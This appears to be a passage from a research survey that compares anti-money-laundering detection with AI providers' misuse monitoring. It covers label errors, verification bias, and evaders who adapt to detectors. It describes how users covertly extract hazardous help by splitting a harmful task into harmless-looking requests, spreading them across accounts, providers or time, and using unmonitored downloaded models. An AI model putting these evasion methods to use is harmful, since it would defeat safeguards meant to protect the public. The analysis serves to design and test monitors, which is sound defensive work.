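| One provider | All use of the company's models | Use of other companies' models | One bank's whole network |
| Several providers | Whatever the companies share | Companies that take no part | Aurora's national view |
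| Downloadable models | Nothing, if users run them on their own computers | Everything | Cash |

A simulator could generate a user's complete activity at all these levels, then delete whatever a given monitor would not have. As with banks, the tester would then have to recalculate the features from what remains, so that a score for "unusual interest in toxins", for example, does not use conversations on another company's service.

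### From single requests to whole accounts

The step from one exchange to one account already has a benchmark. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied users who pursue a harmful task through several requests that each look harmless. They wanted questions on which such a user would really need a powerful model, so they had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if it passed three filters:

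- Several capable models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer.
- A safety-trained Claude model refused it.
- Weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

About 1% of the candidates survived, leaving 50 biology questions, and the same process produced 15 on cybersecurity. The filters address a problem with older tests, whose questions are often so easy that a weak model can answer them or so mild that no model refuses. But the "correct" answer is the one the models agreed on, so some may be wrong.

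Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of questions a user gets right with covert help from a guarded model, minus the share a weak, unguarded model gets right alone. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, but a weak model that consulted it covertly got 50.6% right. The weak model alone did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the uplift was roughly 25 percentage points.

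To measure detectability, they mixed requests that came from the harmful questions with ones that came from the milder originals. The test is demanding because the harmless requests concern the same subjects as the harmful ones. They compared detectors that judged one request at a time with detectors that kept a memory of each user. The memory held up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, chosen from a history of 10 to 400, and a language model judged the user from that selection.

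| Detector | AUC for single requests | AUC for users, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), unmodified | 0.60 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on similar examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Memory helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, much as Aurora's wider view mostly helped the graph neural network. Performance also depended on what the memory kept. A detector that kept only the latest requests worked when many of them were harmful, but it dropped earlier harmful requests when the user also made many ordinary ones.

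Brown and colleagues also report precision at 90% recall. When one in 1,000 of an offender's requests was harmful, precision was 0.3% for single requests and 13.9% with memory. (The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 86.1% for the detector with memory, but this is the share of its alerts that were false.) The contrast exaggerates the benefit of memory, because the first figure is measured over requests and the second over users. As harmful requests became rarer, the single-request detector's precision fell almost in proportion, but the share of users who were harmful evidently did not fall in the same way. A fairer comparison would convert both figures to the same unit, for instance by flagging a user whenever any one request scored above a threshold, and give both detectors the same alert budget.

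### Twelve requests from four accounts

A monitor that tracks each account separately can miss a user who spreads requests across several. Suppose a harmful project takes 12 related requests in a month, and a provider flags any account with at least five. A user who makes three requests from each of four accounts won't be flagged.

| View | Most related requests visible together | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
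| Each account separately | 3 | No |
| Two of the accounts linked | 6 | Yes |
| All four accounts linked | 12 | Yes |
| Two accounts at each of two providers, linked by each | 6 | Yes |
| One account at each of four providers | 3 | No |

The provider needs to link only two of the accounts, and any two will do. Spreading the requests over time can hide the project just as well as spreading them across accounts. If the user made all 12 requests from one account but only one a week, a monitor that keeps requests for four weeks would never have more than four of them at once.

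Linking accounts also creates false alerts. Suppose innocent biologists make one such request a month on average, at random. About 0.4% of them would reach the threshold of five in a given month. If the provider wrongly links four biologists, perhaps because they share a university network, the group will average four requests a month, and about 37% of such groups would reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to 12 for a group of four would cut this to about 0.1%, but the offender would then reach it only if the provider linked all four accounts and the classifier recognised every request. If the classifier had an 80% chance of recognising each request, it would have a 7% chance of recognising all 12.

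A simulator would let a provider look for a better compromise, because the tester knows which accounts belong together. The tester could vary the share of true links the provider finds and the number of false links it makes, then measure recall and false alerts for each combination. The hard part is making the links realistic. If the simulated offender pays for every account with the same card, the test will be too easy.

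Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes an offender keeps using the same account. They argue that opening new accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual, and that providers could make it harder with stronger identity or payment checks, as banks do. Those checks would also affect honest users who prefer not to identify themselves.

### Sharing information between AI providers

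If the four accounts are with four companies, none of the companies can find the pattern alone. A federated classifier would probably not help much. It might make each company better at recognising a suspicious request, but it wouldn't combine the 12 requests across companies, just as a shared model doesn't let a bank follow money into another bank. To find the pattern, the companies would have to share information about particular users.

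Neither the banking experiments nor Brown and colleagues' benchmark measures what AI providers would gain from this. Hertha's design seems the most natural place to start, since it needs little data from each party and leaves decisions with the institution that knows the customer. But payments between banks already pass through a common operator, and requests to different AI companies usually don't. Someone would have to create one, and users might reasonably object to a central record of what they ask.

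The companies could share only a pseudonym, a broad category of concern and a count, rather than whole conversations. In the example, that would be enough to show that one person had made 12 related requests. This would work only if the companies could derive the same pseudonym for the same person, for instance from a phone number or a payment card, and a careful offender would use a different number and card at each company. Sharing might spread mistakes more often than it catches offenders. If one company wrongly suspected a biologist, all four could end up suspecting them.

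Companies might prefer to share only confirmed cases. This would limit that harm, but it would miss the user in the example, because no single company has enough evidence to confirm the case. A simulator could compare these options by giving each company its own filtered log and then adding back only what the others would share under each option. Legal permission alone may not lead to much sharing, since few suspicious activity reports from US banks mention the information sharing that the law already allows.

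### Models that nobody monitors

No sharing arrangement covers a model that the user has downloaded. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with larger open models in place of the weak one. Qwen3-235B got 73% of the questions right both alone and with covert help from GPT-5, though help from Gemini 2.5 raised this to 85%. On these questions, an offender with that open model would have had no reason to contact GPT-5.

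A simulated offender should therefore be able to carry out some steps on a downloaded model, and the tester should delete those steps from every monitor's view. These hidden steps also affect what the test should count. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the offender uses a downloaded model for eight and a monitored service for two. A monitor that flags both requests to the service has perfect recall for the requests it receives, but the offender may need only one more downloaded model to finish the project without the service. Recall per request, recall per offender and the share of projects stopped could then differ widely, and a tester would need the complete log to calculate all three.

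## Missing, wrong and late labels

Even a monitor that could see every payment would need labeled examples to learn from. A label records whether an account or payment is positive (laundering) or negative (innocent). In a simulator, every label is correct and available immediately. Banks have few labels, some of them are wrong, and the most reliable ones can take years to arrive. A tester can remove, corrupt or delay a simulator's labels to reproduce these problems and measure how much worse a detector becomes.

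### Why banks seldom learn the outcome

The usual positive label at a bank is a SAR, which records only a suspicion. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), who worked with DNB, Norway's largest bank, accept this limitation. They argue that a bank's task is to recognise suspicious transactions, not to prove guilt, so a model can learn to predict what investigators would report. This could save investigators a lot of time, but the model also learns their mistakes.

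Labels for the same customer can contradict one another. DNB doesn't tell customers when it reports them, and they can carry on as before until the authorities act. The bank may therefore report the same customer several times and dismiss other alerts about them in between. Jullum and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling transactions instead of customers.

In the United States, the authorities often don't record outcomes in a form that a bank could use. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, found that law enforcement agencies largely don't collect data on how they use bank filings or how the filings affect cases. FinCEN therefore can't give banks full feedback. A 2021 law required the Department of Justice to publish such statistics every year, but none of the agencies it contacted supplied them for the first report. The department has since carried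 out both of GAO's recommendations, and its second report contained more statistics. Still, GAO (2024) found that the government did not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies. In March 2025 the IRS announced a partnership that may help, CI-FIRST (Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats).

Better records wouldn't solve the whole problem, because one case can involve hundreds of filings, and a conviction doesn't show which of them described laundering. The 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards involved 16,172 bank filings, an average of about 437 per case, and led to 96 convictions. Award nominees aren't typical cases, and the filings include routine cash reports.

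### Damaging the labels on purpose

AMLGentex can add four faults to its labels:

- Missing labels: the user chooses what share of accounts keep their labels, and the program removes the rest.
- Random flips: the program gives some accounts the wrong label, with separate probabilities for innocent accounts and launderers. This represents investigators who report a customer out of caution or close a case by mistake.
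- Errors within one pattern: the program mislabels accounts that belong to a chosen laundering pattern, such as a fan-out.
- Guilt by association: the program labels some innocent accounts as launderers because they dealt with one.

The program damages only the training labels and leaves the test labels correct, so any fall in the score comes from what the detector learned. A bank can't isolate this effect, because the same investigators label both its training and test data. If they tend to suspect everyone who has dealt with a launderer, a detector that copies this habit will score well on the bank's test but poorly against correct labels.

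*TRACK* (2026) applies the same principle to a different gap in the labels. It trains its model only on whether each account launders money, then uses the labels of individual payments to test whether the model can pick out the payments that justify flagging an account.

Östman and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by varying the share of accounts with labels. Every model did worse with fewer labels. Two graph neural networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, did best overall and gained the most from extra labels, while the other models gained only modestly. The training and test accounts came from the same network over the same 16 weeks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would find later launderers.

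Bergquist's master's thesis, *Anti-Money Laundering with Unreliable Labels* (2024), which Östman and Callisen supervised, tested more of the faults on an earlier simulator. Bergquist trained models on the first half of a simulated year and used them to find launderers in the second half. Bergquist removed 90% of the training labels at random, then corrupted some of the rest. The table gives average precision on a dataset of about 100,000 accounts, 2.9% of which belonged to launderers. GAT is a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and XGBoost uses decision trees.

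| Training labels | Wrong labels | GAT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All present and correct | 0 | 0.281 | 0.246 |
| 90% removed | 0 | 0.234 | 0.181 |
| 90% removed, 25% of launderers marked innocent | 72 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| 90% removed, 25% of launderers' innocent neighbours marked as launderers | 195 | 0.183 | 0.167 |
| 90% removed, 25% of innocent accounts marked as launderers | 2,426 | 0.157 | 0.075 |

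Marking innocent accounts as launderers did the most damage, partly because there are so many more innocent accounts to mislabel. After the flips, only 290 of the 2,716 accounts marked as launderers were actually launderers. Guilt by association seems to have done more harm per wrong label, at least to GAT, whose score fell by 0.051 with 195 such errors and by 0.077 with the 2,426 flipped innocent accounts. But GAT's scores varied a good deal between runs, so this comparison is only suggestive.

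On a harder dataset, where 0.6% of accounts were launderers, the same 25% rate of false accusations reduced GAT's average precision from 0.079 to 0.006, about what random guessing would give. Only 58 of the 2,542 accounts labeled as launderers actually were, so about 98% of the positive labels were false. A bank where 98% of alerts are false would have equally poor labels if it treated every alert as a confirmed case.

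Errors within one pattern made little difference, but they changed at most 16 labels on the dataset in the table, so this result is weak evidence. The ranking of models isn't reliable either. GraphSAGE was among the best models in Östman and colleagues' experiment, but in Bergquist's its average precision fell from 0.256 to 0.056 when 90% of the labels were missing. A tester would have to repeat the comparison on data that resembles their own.

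Both experiments probably understate the harm from missing labels. When a tester removes labels at random, the remaining ones still cover most kinds of launderer. At a bank, the missing labels belong mainly to launderers who never triggered an alert, and who may differ from those the bank caught.

### Judging a new detector by an old one's finds

Verification bias arises when investigators check only the cases that an earlier detector flagged. Suppose a bank has 200 offenders among its customers. Its old detector found 80 of them, and the bank counts the other 120 as innocent. A new detector catches 72 of the 80 known offenders and 30 of the 120 unknown ones. The bank calculates the new detector's recall as 72/80, or 90%, but the true recall is 102/200, or 51%. The bank also counts the 30 new finds as false positives.

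The bias can also make a bank choose the worse of two detectors. Suppose detectors A and B each raise 500 alerts, but B catches fewer of the known offenders and many more of the unknown ones than A does.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Known offenders caught (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Unknown offenders caught (of 120) | 30 | 90 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 75% |
| True recall | 51% | 75% |
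| Measured precision | 14.4% | 12% |
| True precision | 20.4% | 30% |

B is clearly better, but A looks better on both measures because it resembles the old detector. If the bank adopts A, A's alerts will supply the next set of labels, and the next comparison will favour detectors that resemble A.

The bank could avoid this by investigating all the alerts from both detectors. If its investigators judged them correctly, they would confirm 102 offenders from A and 150 from B. The bank would then know that B's recall is about 1.5 times A's and would choose the right detector, even though it couldn't calculate either recall without knowing that there are 200 offenders in total.

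Verification bias also affects training. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) studies mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. In its training data, every account without a confirmed label counts as negative, so an undetected ring of mules "is taught to the model as normal". SynthAML avoids these false negatives because it covers only customers who triggered an alert. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias, but point out that the alternative is to use customers without labels.

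A simulator can reproduce the bias and measure it. The tester runs an old detector on the population, reveals the true labels only for the accounts that detector flags, and trains a new detector on the resulting labels. The tester then scores the new detector twice, once against those labels, as a bank would have to, and once against the true labels for the whole population. The difference between the two scores is the error a real operator would make without noticing. The AMLGentex paper describes no such option, but it should be fairly easy to add.

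### Sampling below the threshold

Banks examine some activity that raised no alert. The Central Bank of the UAE's *2.4. Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* tells institutions with larger transaction volumes to consider "above-the-line and below-the-line testing", where the line is the alert threshold. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes below-the-line testing as one of two tests banks use to decide whether to change a threshold.

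A bank whose filter flags customers who deposit $30,000 in cash within fifteen days might also investigate a sample of customers who deposited between $25,000 and $30,000. If many of them look suspicious, the threshold is probably too high. US examiners check transactions below the threshold too. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let the number of available staff determine the test results.

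This method finds people who nearly triggered an existing rule. A launderer who uses bank transfers instead of cash would be far below the cash threshold, so a sample taken just under it would miss them.

A random sample of all unflagged accounts could include anyone, but it has to be very large. If investigators find no offenders in a sample of 3,000, the 95% upper limit on the share of offenders is 0.1%, or about 1,000 in a million accounts. If a million accounts included the 120 missed offenders from the earlier example, a sample of this size would have about a 70% chance of containing none of them. The upper limit also assumes that investigators recognise every offender they examine. If they recognise only 80%, it rises to about 1,250 in a million.

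### Which cases to count as innocent

A detector also needs negative examples, which a bank can get mainly from ordinary transactions that nobody has investigated or from alerts that investigators examined and didn't report. Jullum and colleagues tested both. Their training data, from April 2014 to June 2016, contained 13,782 randomly chosen ordinary transactions, 13,782 alerted transactions that the bank didn't report and 603 that it did. They kept the size of the training set the same to make the comparison fair, and tested the models on data from the following six months.

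| Training data | AUC, all test transactions | AUC, alerted transactions only | Share to examine to find 95% of reported transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.907 | 0.822 | 31.5% |
| Without unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 | 37.3% |
| Without ordinary transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 | 45.2% |

The unreported alerts are valuable because they resemble the reported ones. A model trained without them gave many of them a high probability of being reported. Ordinary transactions are easier to recognise, but a model trained without ordinary transactions ranked too many of them highly. Jullum and colleagues suspect that banks often ignore unreported alerts because they don't store them. AI providers could make the same mistake by keeping records of banned accounts but not of accounts that reviewers cleared.

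The best of these models also needed 36% fewer investigations than the bank's existing process to find 95% of the reported transactions. But this comparison uses the bank's own reports as the correct labels, so verification bias applies, and any laundering among the ordinary transactions counts as innocent. The model's inputs included how often earlier transactions by the same people had led to alerts and reports, so its predictions may partly reflect the bank's past suspicions.

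Researchers have also tried not to assume that uninvestigated accounts are innocent. In positive-unlabelled learning, the model has some confirmed positives and a large group of accounts that might be either. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses the method to look for illicit massage businesses, cites a basic result that Elkan and Noto published in 2008. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, each offender has the same chance c of having a label. For an account with features x,

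P(labelled | x) = c × P(offender | x)

In the earlier example, c is 80/200, or 0.4. If a model gives an account a 20% chance of having a label, the account has a 0.2/0.4, or 50%, chance of belonging to an offender. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the accounts, so it won't help a bank decide which 500 to investigate.

The order does change if some offenders are more likely than others to have a label. Suppose 100 of the 200 offenders use cash and 100 use transfers, and the old detector found 75 of the cash users and five of the others. Then c is 0.75 for cash and 0.05 for transfers. A model trained on these labels would score a transfer user 15 times lower than a cash user with equally strong evidence of guilt, and no single correction would fix both groups. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that most work in the field assumes random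 labels and roughly balanced classes. It proposes a method for rare positives that are hard to tell from negatives, which is closer to the situation in AML.

*MINT* (2026) applies positive-unlabelled learning to financial networks. During training, each unlabelled account counts as positive with weight π and negative with weight 1 − π, where π is the estimated share of illicit accounts. In one of its datasets, 1,004 of 1.8 million accounts (0.056%) are illicit. If π were set at that rate, an unlabelled account would count as 99.944% negative, almost the same as assuming it is innocent. The formula also averages the labelled and unlabelled accounts separately, so each confirmed positive gets much more weight than an unlabelled account. This difference in weight may matter more than π.

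*Clue-Guided Money Laundering Group Discovery* (2026) covers a later stage, when investigators have confirmed a few accounts and want to find the rest of the group. The model treats the surrounding accounts as unlabelled, then learns from those that analysts confirm or clear. This seems more promising for an AI provider with an outside lead, because each cleared account is a true negative that resembles an offender.

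### Bans, reviewers and AI judges

An AI provider can get labels from bans, human reviewers, other AI models acting as judges, and the few campaigns its investigators have studied in depth.

Bans are the most plentiful labels. Anthropic's ban reversals in the first half of 2026 equaled 0.4% of its bans and 10.6% of the appeals. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were mistaken, because most banned users didn't appeal, and those who did were probably more likely to be innocent.

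Bans for reasons other than dangerous misuse may be a bigger problem than mistaken bans. If a provider trained a dangerous-misuse monitor on all its bans, many of the positive labels could be false, and this kind of error did the most damage in Bergquist's experiment. The provider would have to record the reason for each ban and train only on the relevant bans. Providers can also mislabel users by association, for instance by banning a whole cluster of accounts because they share infrastructure.

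A ban also applies to a whole account, not to particular conversations. A user who spent a year on homework and a week on malware gets one label covering both. A tester could copy the design of *TRACK* by training an account-level monitor on simulated bans alone and checking whether it directs investigators to the week spent on malware.

A banned account's record usually ends at the ban, so a model might learn to recognise accounts that stop suddenly. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* discusses a similar problem with choosing the date at which to cut off an innocent account's history. The researcher has to choose this date, and the paper recommends stating the choice and tying it to an event that doesn't depend on the account's own activity. An AI provider could cut off each innocent user's record on the date that a randomly chosen banned user was banned.

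Human reviewers can judge individual conversations, but simple agreement rates make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100,000 conversations and each flags 200, with 80 flagged by both. They agree on 99.76% of all the conversations, but on only a quarter of the 320 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Providers should therefore report agreement on the flagged conversations separately.

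Test sets can hide such disagreement. BELLS required two experts to agree, which makes its labels more trustworthy but may have left out some of the prompts that reviewers find hardest. A classifier could do worse on these than on the rest.

AI judges can label far more conversations than people can, but they can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two judges each miss 20% of harmful conversations and their mistakes are independent, their misses will overlap on only 4% of those conversations. If they are versions of the same model and make the same mistakes, they will miss the same 20% and agree perfectly. In a simulator, a tester can compare each judge's labels with the true labels and measure how many mistakes the judges share.

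A provider might also use the same AI judge to label the training data and the test data. A classifier would then score well by copying the judge's mistakes, just as a bank's detector scores well by copying its investigators' habits. Cheap labels from a judge may be good enough for training, but the test labels should be more accurate, even if there are far fewer.

The best labels probably come from campaigns that investigators have studied in depth. There are too few of these to train on, and they would be more useful in a test. But they include only campaigns that someone noticed. A provider that measured recall only on campaigns its own classifier had uncovered would repeat the mistake in the example of 200 offenders.

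### When the truth arrives late

Östman and colleagues describe late feedback as part of the problem, but none of the four faults AMLGentex simulates delays a label. According to the case study *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, official investigations can take months, and developers often reject models that need labelled examples.

If a bank or AI provider treats unlabelled accounts as innocent, an offender whose label arrives late is wrongly labelled until then. Suppose investigators take three months to confirm an offender, and a provider trains its monitor on the last six months of activity. Every offender who started in the last three months is then labelled innocent in the training data. If these offenders use a new method, the monitor learns to treat that method as harmless.

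Jullum and colleagues trained their model on transactions up to the end of June 2016 and tested it on later ones, which is more realistic than mixing the dates. But some of June's alerts were probably still under investigation on 1 July, so a bank training the model then would have had fewer labels than the researchers did. A tester can reproduce this delay in a simulator by recording when each label becomes known and training the detector only on labels known by the training date.

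AI providers would get their labels after very different delays. An AI judge can label a conversation in seconds, a reviewer might take days, and a campaign may take months to investigate. The faster labels are generally less reliable. A provider could wait three months before counting any unlabelled account as innocent, which would keep most recent offenders out of the negatives. But the monitor would have no examples of honest use from those months, so it might flag many honest users for trying something new after a new model is released.

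## Evaders who adapt to the detector

Late labels matter mostly because offenders change their methods before the labels arrive. Some changes, such as a move to a new payment app, have nothing to do with the detector. An adaptive evader, by contrast, is a monitored person who changes behaviour in response to detection. Testing a detector against an adaptive evader is harder because the result depends on what the evader can find out and how well they learn.

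AML researchers have modeled adaptive launderers in several ways. In the simplest design, the launderers switch methods on a fixed day. In others, a program edits laundering schemes to lower a detector's score, trained evaders act in a simulated economy, or launderers watch which accounts the authorities freeze.

### A switch on a fixed day

Östman and colleagues used AMLGentex for the simplest design. During the first 56 of 112 simulated days, their launderers use only fan-ins, fan-outs and bipartite transfers, in which one group of accounts pays another. After day 56 they use three other patterns:

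- In a scatter-gather, one account pays several others, which all pay the same final account.
- In a gather-scatter, several accounts pay one, which then pays several others.
- In a stack, money passes from one group of accounts to a second and then to a third.

The researchers trained the detectors on days 1 to 56, then tested them on 56-day windows that started progressively later, so each overlapped less with the training period. Detection got worse at first, recovered when the overlap was down to about half, and then got worse again.

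The structure of the new patterns explains the recovery. At half overlap, the test window runs from day 29 to day 84 and includes the first four weeks after the switch. AMLGentex completes each layer of a scatter-gather before it starts the next, so the scheme begins as a fan-out. A gather-scatter begins as a fan-in. The detectors had already learned both shapes, and the new patterns involve many more payments than the old ones, so the window contained many familiar openings. Later windows contain mostly the second halves of the schemes, which look less like the training data. Average precision also rises with prevalence, so some of the recovery may be due to more launderers being active in the window.

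A tester who used only the half-overlap window would therefore have been too optimistic about how well the detectors catch new methods. The detectors had trained on half of that window. Only the window from day 57 to day 112 shares no days with the training period, and even there the new patterns contain pieces of the old ones. A harder test would have the launderers switch to patterns with no such pieces.

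The launderers in this experiment would have switched on day 57 however many of them the detector had caught. Östman and colleagues acknowledge that AMLGentex "does not model a dynamic feedback loop where criminals learn from detection". The experiment measures how quickly a detector goes out of date, but it can't measure how much an offender gains by paying attention to the detector.

### Edits that lower a detector's score

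Chen and colleagues used a detector to shape the simulated launderers in TransXion. They trained a language model to edit existing laundering schemes. The model can add an intermediary account, merge similar accounts, split a flow among several recipients, or change the amount or time of a payment.

1. The language model proposes several alternative sequences of edits for one scheme.
2. A detector trained in advance examines the network before and after each edit. The program combines the detector's F1, AUC and AP into a single score.
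3. The language model earns a reward in proportion to the fall in that score. It loses reward for edits that the program can't carry out.
4. The program compares each sequence's total reward with the average for the group and makes the better sequences more likely in future.

For instance, if four sequences lower the score by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, the average reduction is 0.03, so training favours the fourth sequence and discourages the first two.

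The program inserts each edited scheme whole into a network of ordinary accounts. It searches for accounts whose profiles suit the scheme's roles and a period when the payments fit, and it rejects the scheme if it can't find both.

TransXion differs from older datasets in many ways, so its low detection scores don't show how much the editing lowered them. To isolate that effect, Chen and colleagues edited the laundering schemes in AMLworld and left the rest of the network unchanged. They tested Multi-GIN, a graph neural network, and XGBoost, a decision-tree model.

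| How the edits were chosen | Multi-GIN, AP | XGBoost, AP |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Language model without feedback | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Language model trained on a detector's feedback | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| Language model trained on a decision-tree detector's feedback | 0.430 | – |

XGBoost's AP rose from 0.376 to 0.401 with the edits made without feedback. Perhaps the language model made similar changes to many schemes, which gave the decision trees a new pattern to detect. Only the edits guided by a detector made both models perform worse, and Chen and colleagues conclude that guidance is necessary to make a dataset reliably harder.

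This seems right for XGBoost but less clear for Multi-GIN. Guided edits lowered Multi-GIN's AP by 0.126, but unguided edits alone lowered it by 0.100, about four fifths as much. For F1, unguided edits account for closer to half of the drop. A tester who compared only the first and third rows would have attributed the AP drop to the evader's learning, though most of it came from simply rearranging the schemes.

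In the last row, edits guided by a decision-tree model hurt the graph model more than any others did. This is surprising, because one would expect an evader to do most harm to the kind of detector it practised on. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the edits produce schemes that are hard for detectors in general. They may be right, but they give only one figure for each condition and no measure of variation between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

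The loop also gives the evader information that no real launderer has. F1 and AP depend on the true labels of all the payments, including other criminals' payments, but a launderer learns at most what happened to their own accounts. The detectors, however, seem to have trained on edited schemes before the test. This pushes the result in the opposite direction, because a bank would not have that advantage when a method first appears.

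More seriously, the reward does not depend on whether the money gets laundered. The program checks that payments have valid endpoints, non-negative amounts and a consistent order, but a scheme that delivers half the money to the wrong person could receive the same reward as one that delivers it all correctly. An evader trained this way might become hard to detect partly because it gets worse at laundering.

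The published TransXion dataset is also fixed, so its offenders, who adapted to the detector used to build it, don't respond to detectors tested on it later. To test its own detector against an evader that adapts to it, a bank would have to rerun the editing with that detector in the loop. This is possible because the code is public.

### Where trained evaders start

Korolev, who works for the screening company AIDECISIONS, built a simulator from snapshots of real blockchains to probe the company's detector of criminal addresses. Eight types of evader, with goals of their own, learned by trial and error in the simulator. They include a launderer who uses mixers (services that pool many people's money to hide where it came from), one who exploits differences between countries' rules, and one who tries to cash out through an exchange. The simulator can block an action, for example when a bridge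 (a service that moves funds between blockchains) doesn't hold enough money to complete a transfer.

An evader trained like this can end up repeating one action forever, and then the test covers only one trick. Three of the eight types had this problem in an earlier version. Korolev expected to fix it by giving the evaders real data about their position in the network, but they passed seven of the eight checks even when that data was replaced with zeros. Giving them a memory of their earlier actions did help.

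The evaders then acted from two sets of starting addresses. For each set, Korolev compared the detector's scores for the addresses the evaders touched with the background level of scores.

| Starting addresses | Mean baseline score | Verdict on the eight types |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 addresses with the highest detector scores | 0.273 | All detected |
| 2,000 addresses chosen at random | 0.109 | All undetected |

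From the random start, no type's mean score was more than 0.037 above the baseline, and Korolev had decided in advance to count any difference below 0.05 as undetected. Results from the high-scoring start were misleading because the evaders began among suspicious addresses and sent money to others in the same group. Their scores therefore reflected the addresses around them much more than their own behaviour.

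An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. If it based its simulated offenders on accounts its monitor had flagged, the monitor would recognise much of their history before they did anything wrong. The tester should choose starting accounts without using the monitor's scores, and could run the test from two starting sets to check that the conclusion doesn't change.

The second verdict also needs care. It is based on mean scores, which can stay low even if a few addresses score high enough to raise an alert, so recall at a fixed alert budget would have been more informative. A low score could mean that the evaders had learned to hide, or that simulated crime doesn't resemble the real crime the detector trained on. Korolev doesn't claim that the simulated economy models any real market, and reports separately that the detector flagged many addresses from real cases. Still, the company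 had good reason to prefer the first verdict but published the second, which makes the warning about starting points more convincing.

### Learning from frozen accounts

A real launderer rarely sees a detector's score but does notice when an account stops working. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model this as a repeated game. In each round, banks report their suspicions, a regulator freezes some accounts, and the launderers see which ones. They take the lowest score among the frozen accounts as an estimate of the threshold. They can then split payments, change their timing, choose another route or replace accounts, and they pick whatever maximises

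value laundered − (chance of detection × penalty) − cost of the change.

This is closer to a criminal's actual choice than a reward for lowering a score, because an evader gains nothing without laundering money. But it generously assumes that launderers can find the lowest score among the frozen accounts, even though a bank doesn't reveal those scores. In practice, they could only compare the accounts they lost with the ones they kept.

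The paper is mainly about how to reward banks for honest reporting. Under the proposed scheme, a bank earns credit each period for accurate warnings about a payment that later proves illicit. A factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much early warnings count. When γ is 0.9, a warning ten periods before confirmation keeps about 35% of its value, and when γ is 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%. The argument is that with a high γ, the system acts on early signs before launderers can respond, and they find it cheaper not to adapt.

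Ni and colleagues illustrated this on ten days of synthetic AMLworld data, training the detectors on the first eight days and letting the evader adapt on the last two. The evader could split each payment into α smaller ones and reduce its payment frequency to a fraction β of normal, with a penalty of (α − 1)² + (1 − β)² for these changes.

| Policy | AP on day 9 | AP on day 10 | Average loss | Splitting (α) | Frequency (β) |
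|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.474 | 0.469 | – | – | – |
| Fixed threshold | 0.413 | 0.401 | 13.7% | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| Rewards with γ = 0.5 | 0.457 | 0.449 | 3.9% | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| Rewards with γ = 0.9 | 0.468 | 0.464 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.91 |

The evader more than doubled its number of payments per transfer against the fixed threshold, at a cost of 1.81. It hardly changed anything against the strongest reward scheme, where its cost was 0.05. Most of the damage came on the first day of adaptation, but two days are too few to show whether the evader would have kept improving.

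The result also depends heavily on the researchers' choice of cost formula. If splitting a payment had cost a tenth as much, the evader would presumably have split more under every policy. The researchers say their figures illustrate the theory but don't establish it.

The theory compares the regulator's losses over T rounds with those of the best single policy in hindsight, and the gap includes a term proportional to T(1 − γ)². For any fixed γ below 1, the gap therefore still grows in proportion to T, as it does for a fixed threshold, though the multiplier (1 − γ)² falls from 0.25 when γ is 0.5 to 0.01 when γ is 0.9. The comparison also assumes that evaders would have made the same payments under the alternative policy, whereas real evaders would have behaved differently. Ni and colleagues note that a guarantee against evaders who respond in this way is generally impossible.

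There is little direct evidence that launderers learn thresholds. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs of it in bank data. ("Smurfing" means breaking a large sum into small payments.) The journal version (2025) reports a null result on real data and says this raises confidence in AML controls without proving that they work. The null result could also mean that launderers knew the thresholds and avoided them in ways the test didn't look for. But it suggests that a test in which every launderer knows the threshold is pessimistic.

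### What a test has to fix

How strong the evader appears in these experiments depends on four of the tester's decisions: what the evader knows, how many attempts it gets, how heavily each change is penalized, and whether the crime still has to succeed. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) show how much these decisions matter. They attacked a version of Multi-GIN on AMLworld data by changing who receives a payment, but not its sender, amount or time.

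In the main experiment, the evader could redirect only laundering payments, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. It knew everything about the detector, the network and the labels. A program searched for the most damaging changes, drew 50 versions and kept the one that hurt the detector most. When the evader redirected half its payments, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by up to a fifth. When it redirected 5% or less, the area fell by less than 5%. Redirecting the same number of payments at random did much less damage, so most of the effect came from choosing the changes well.

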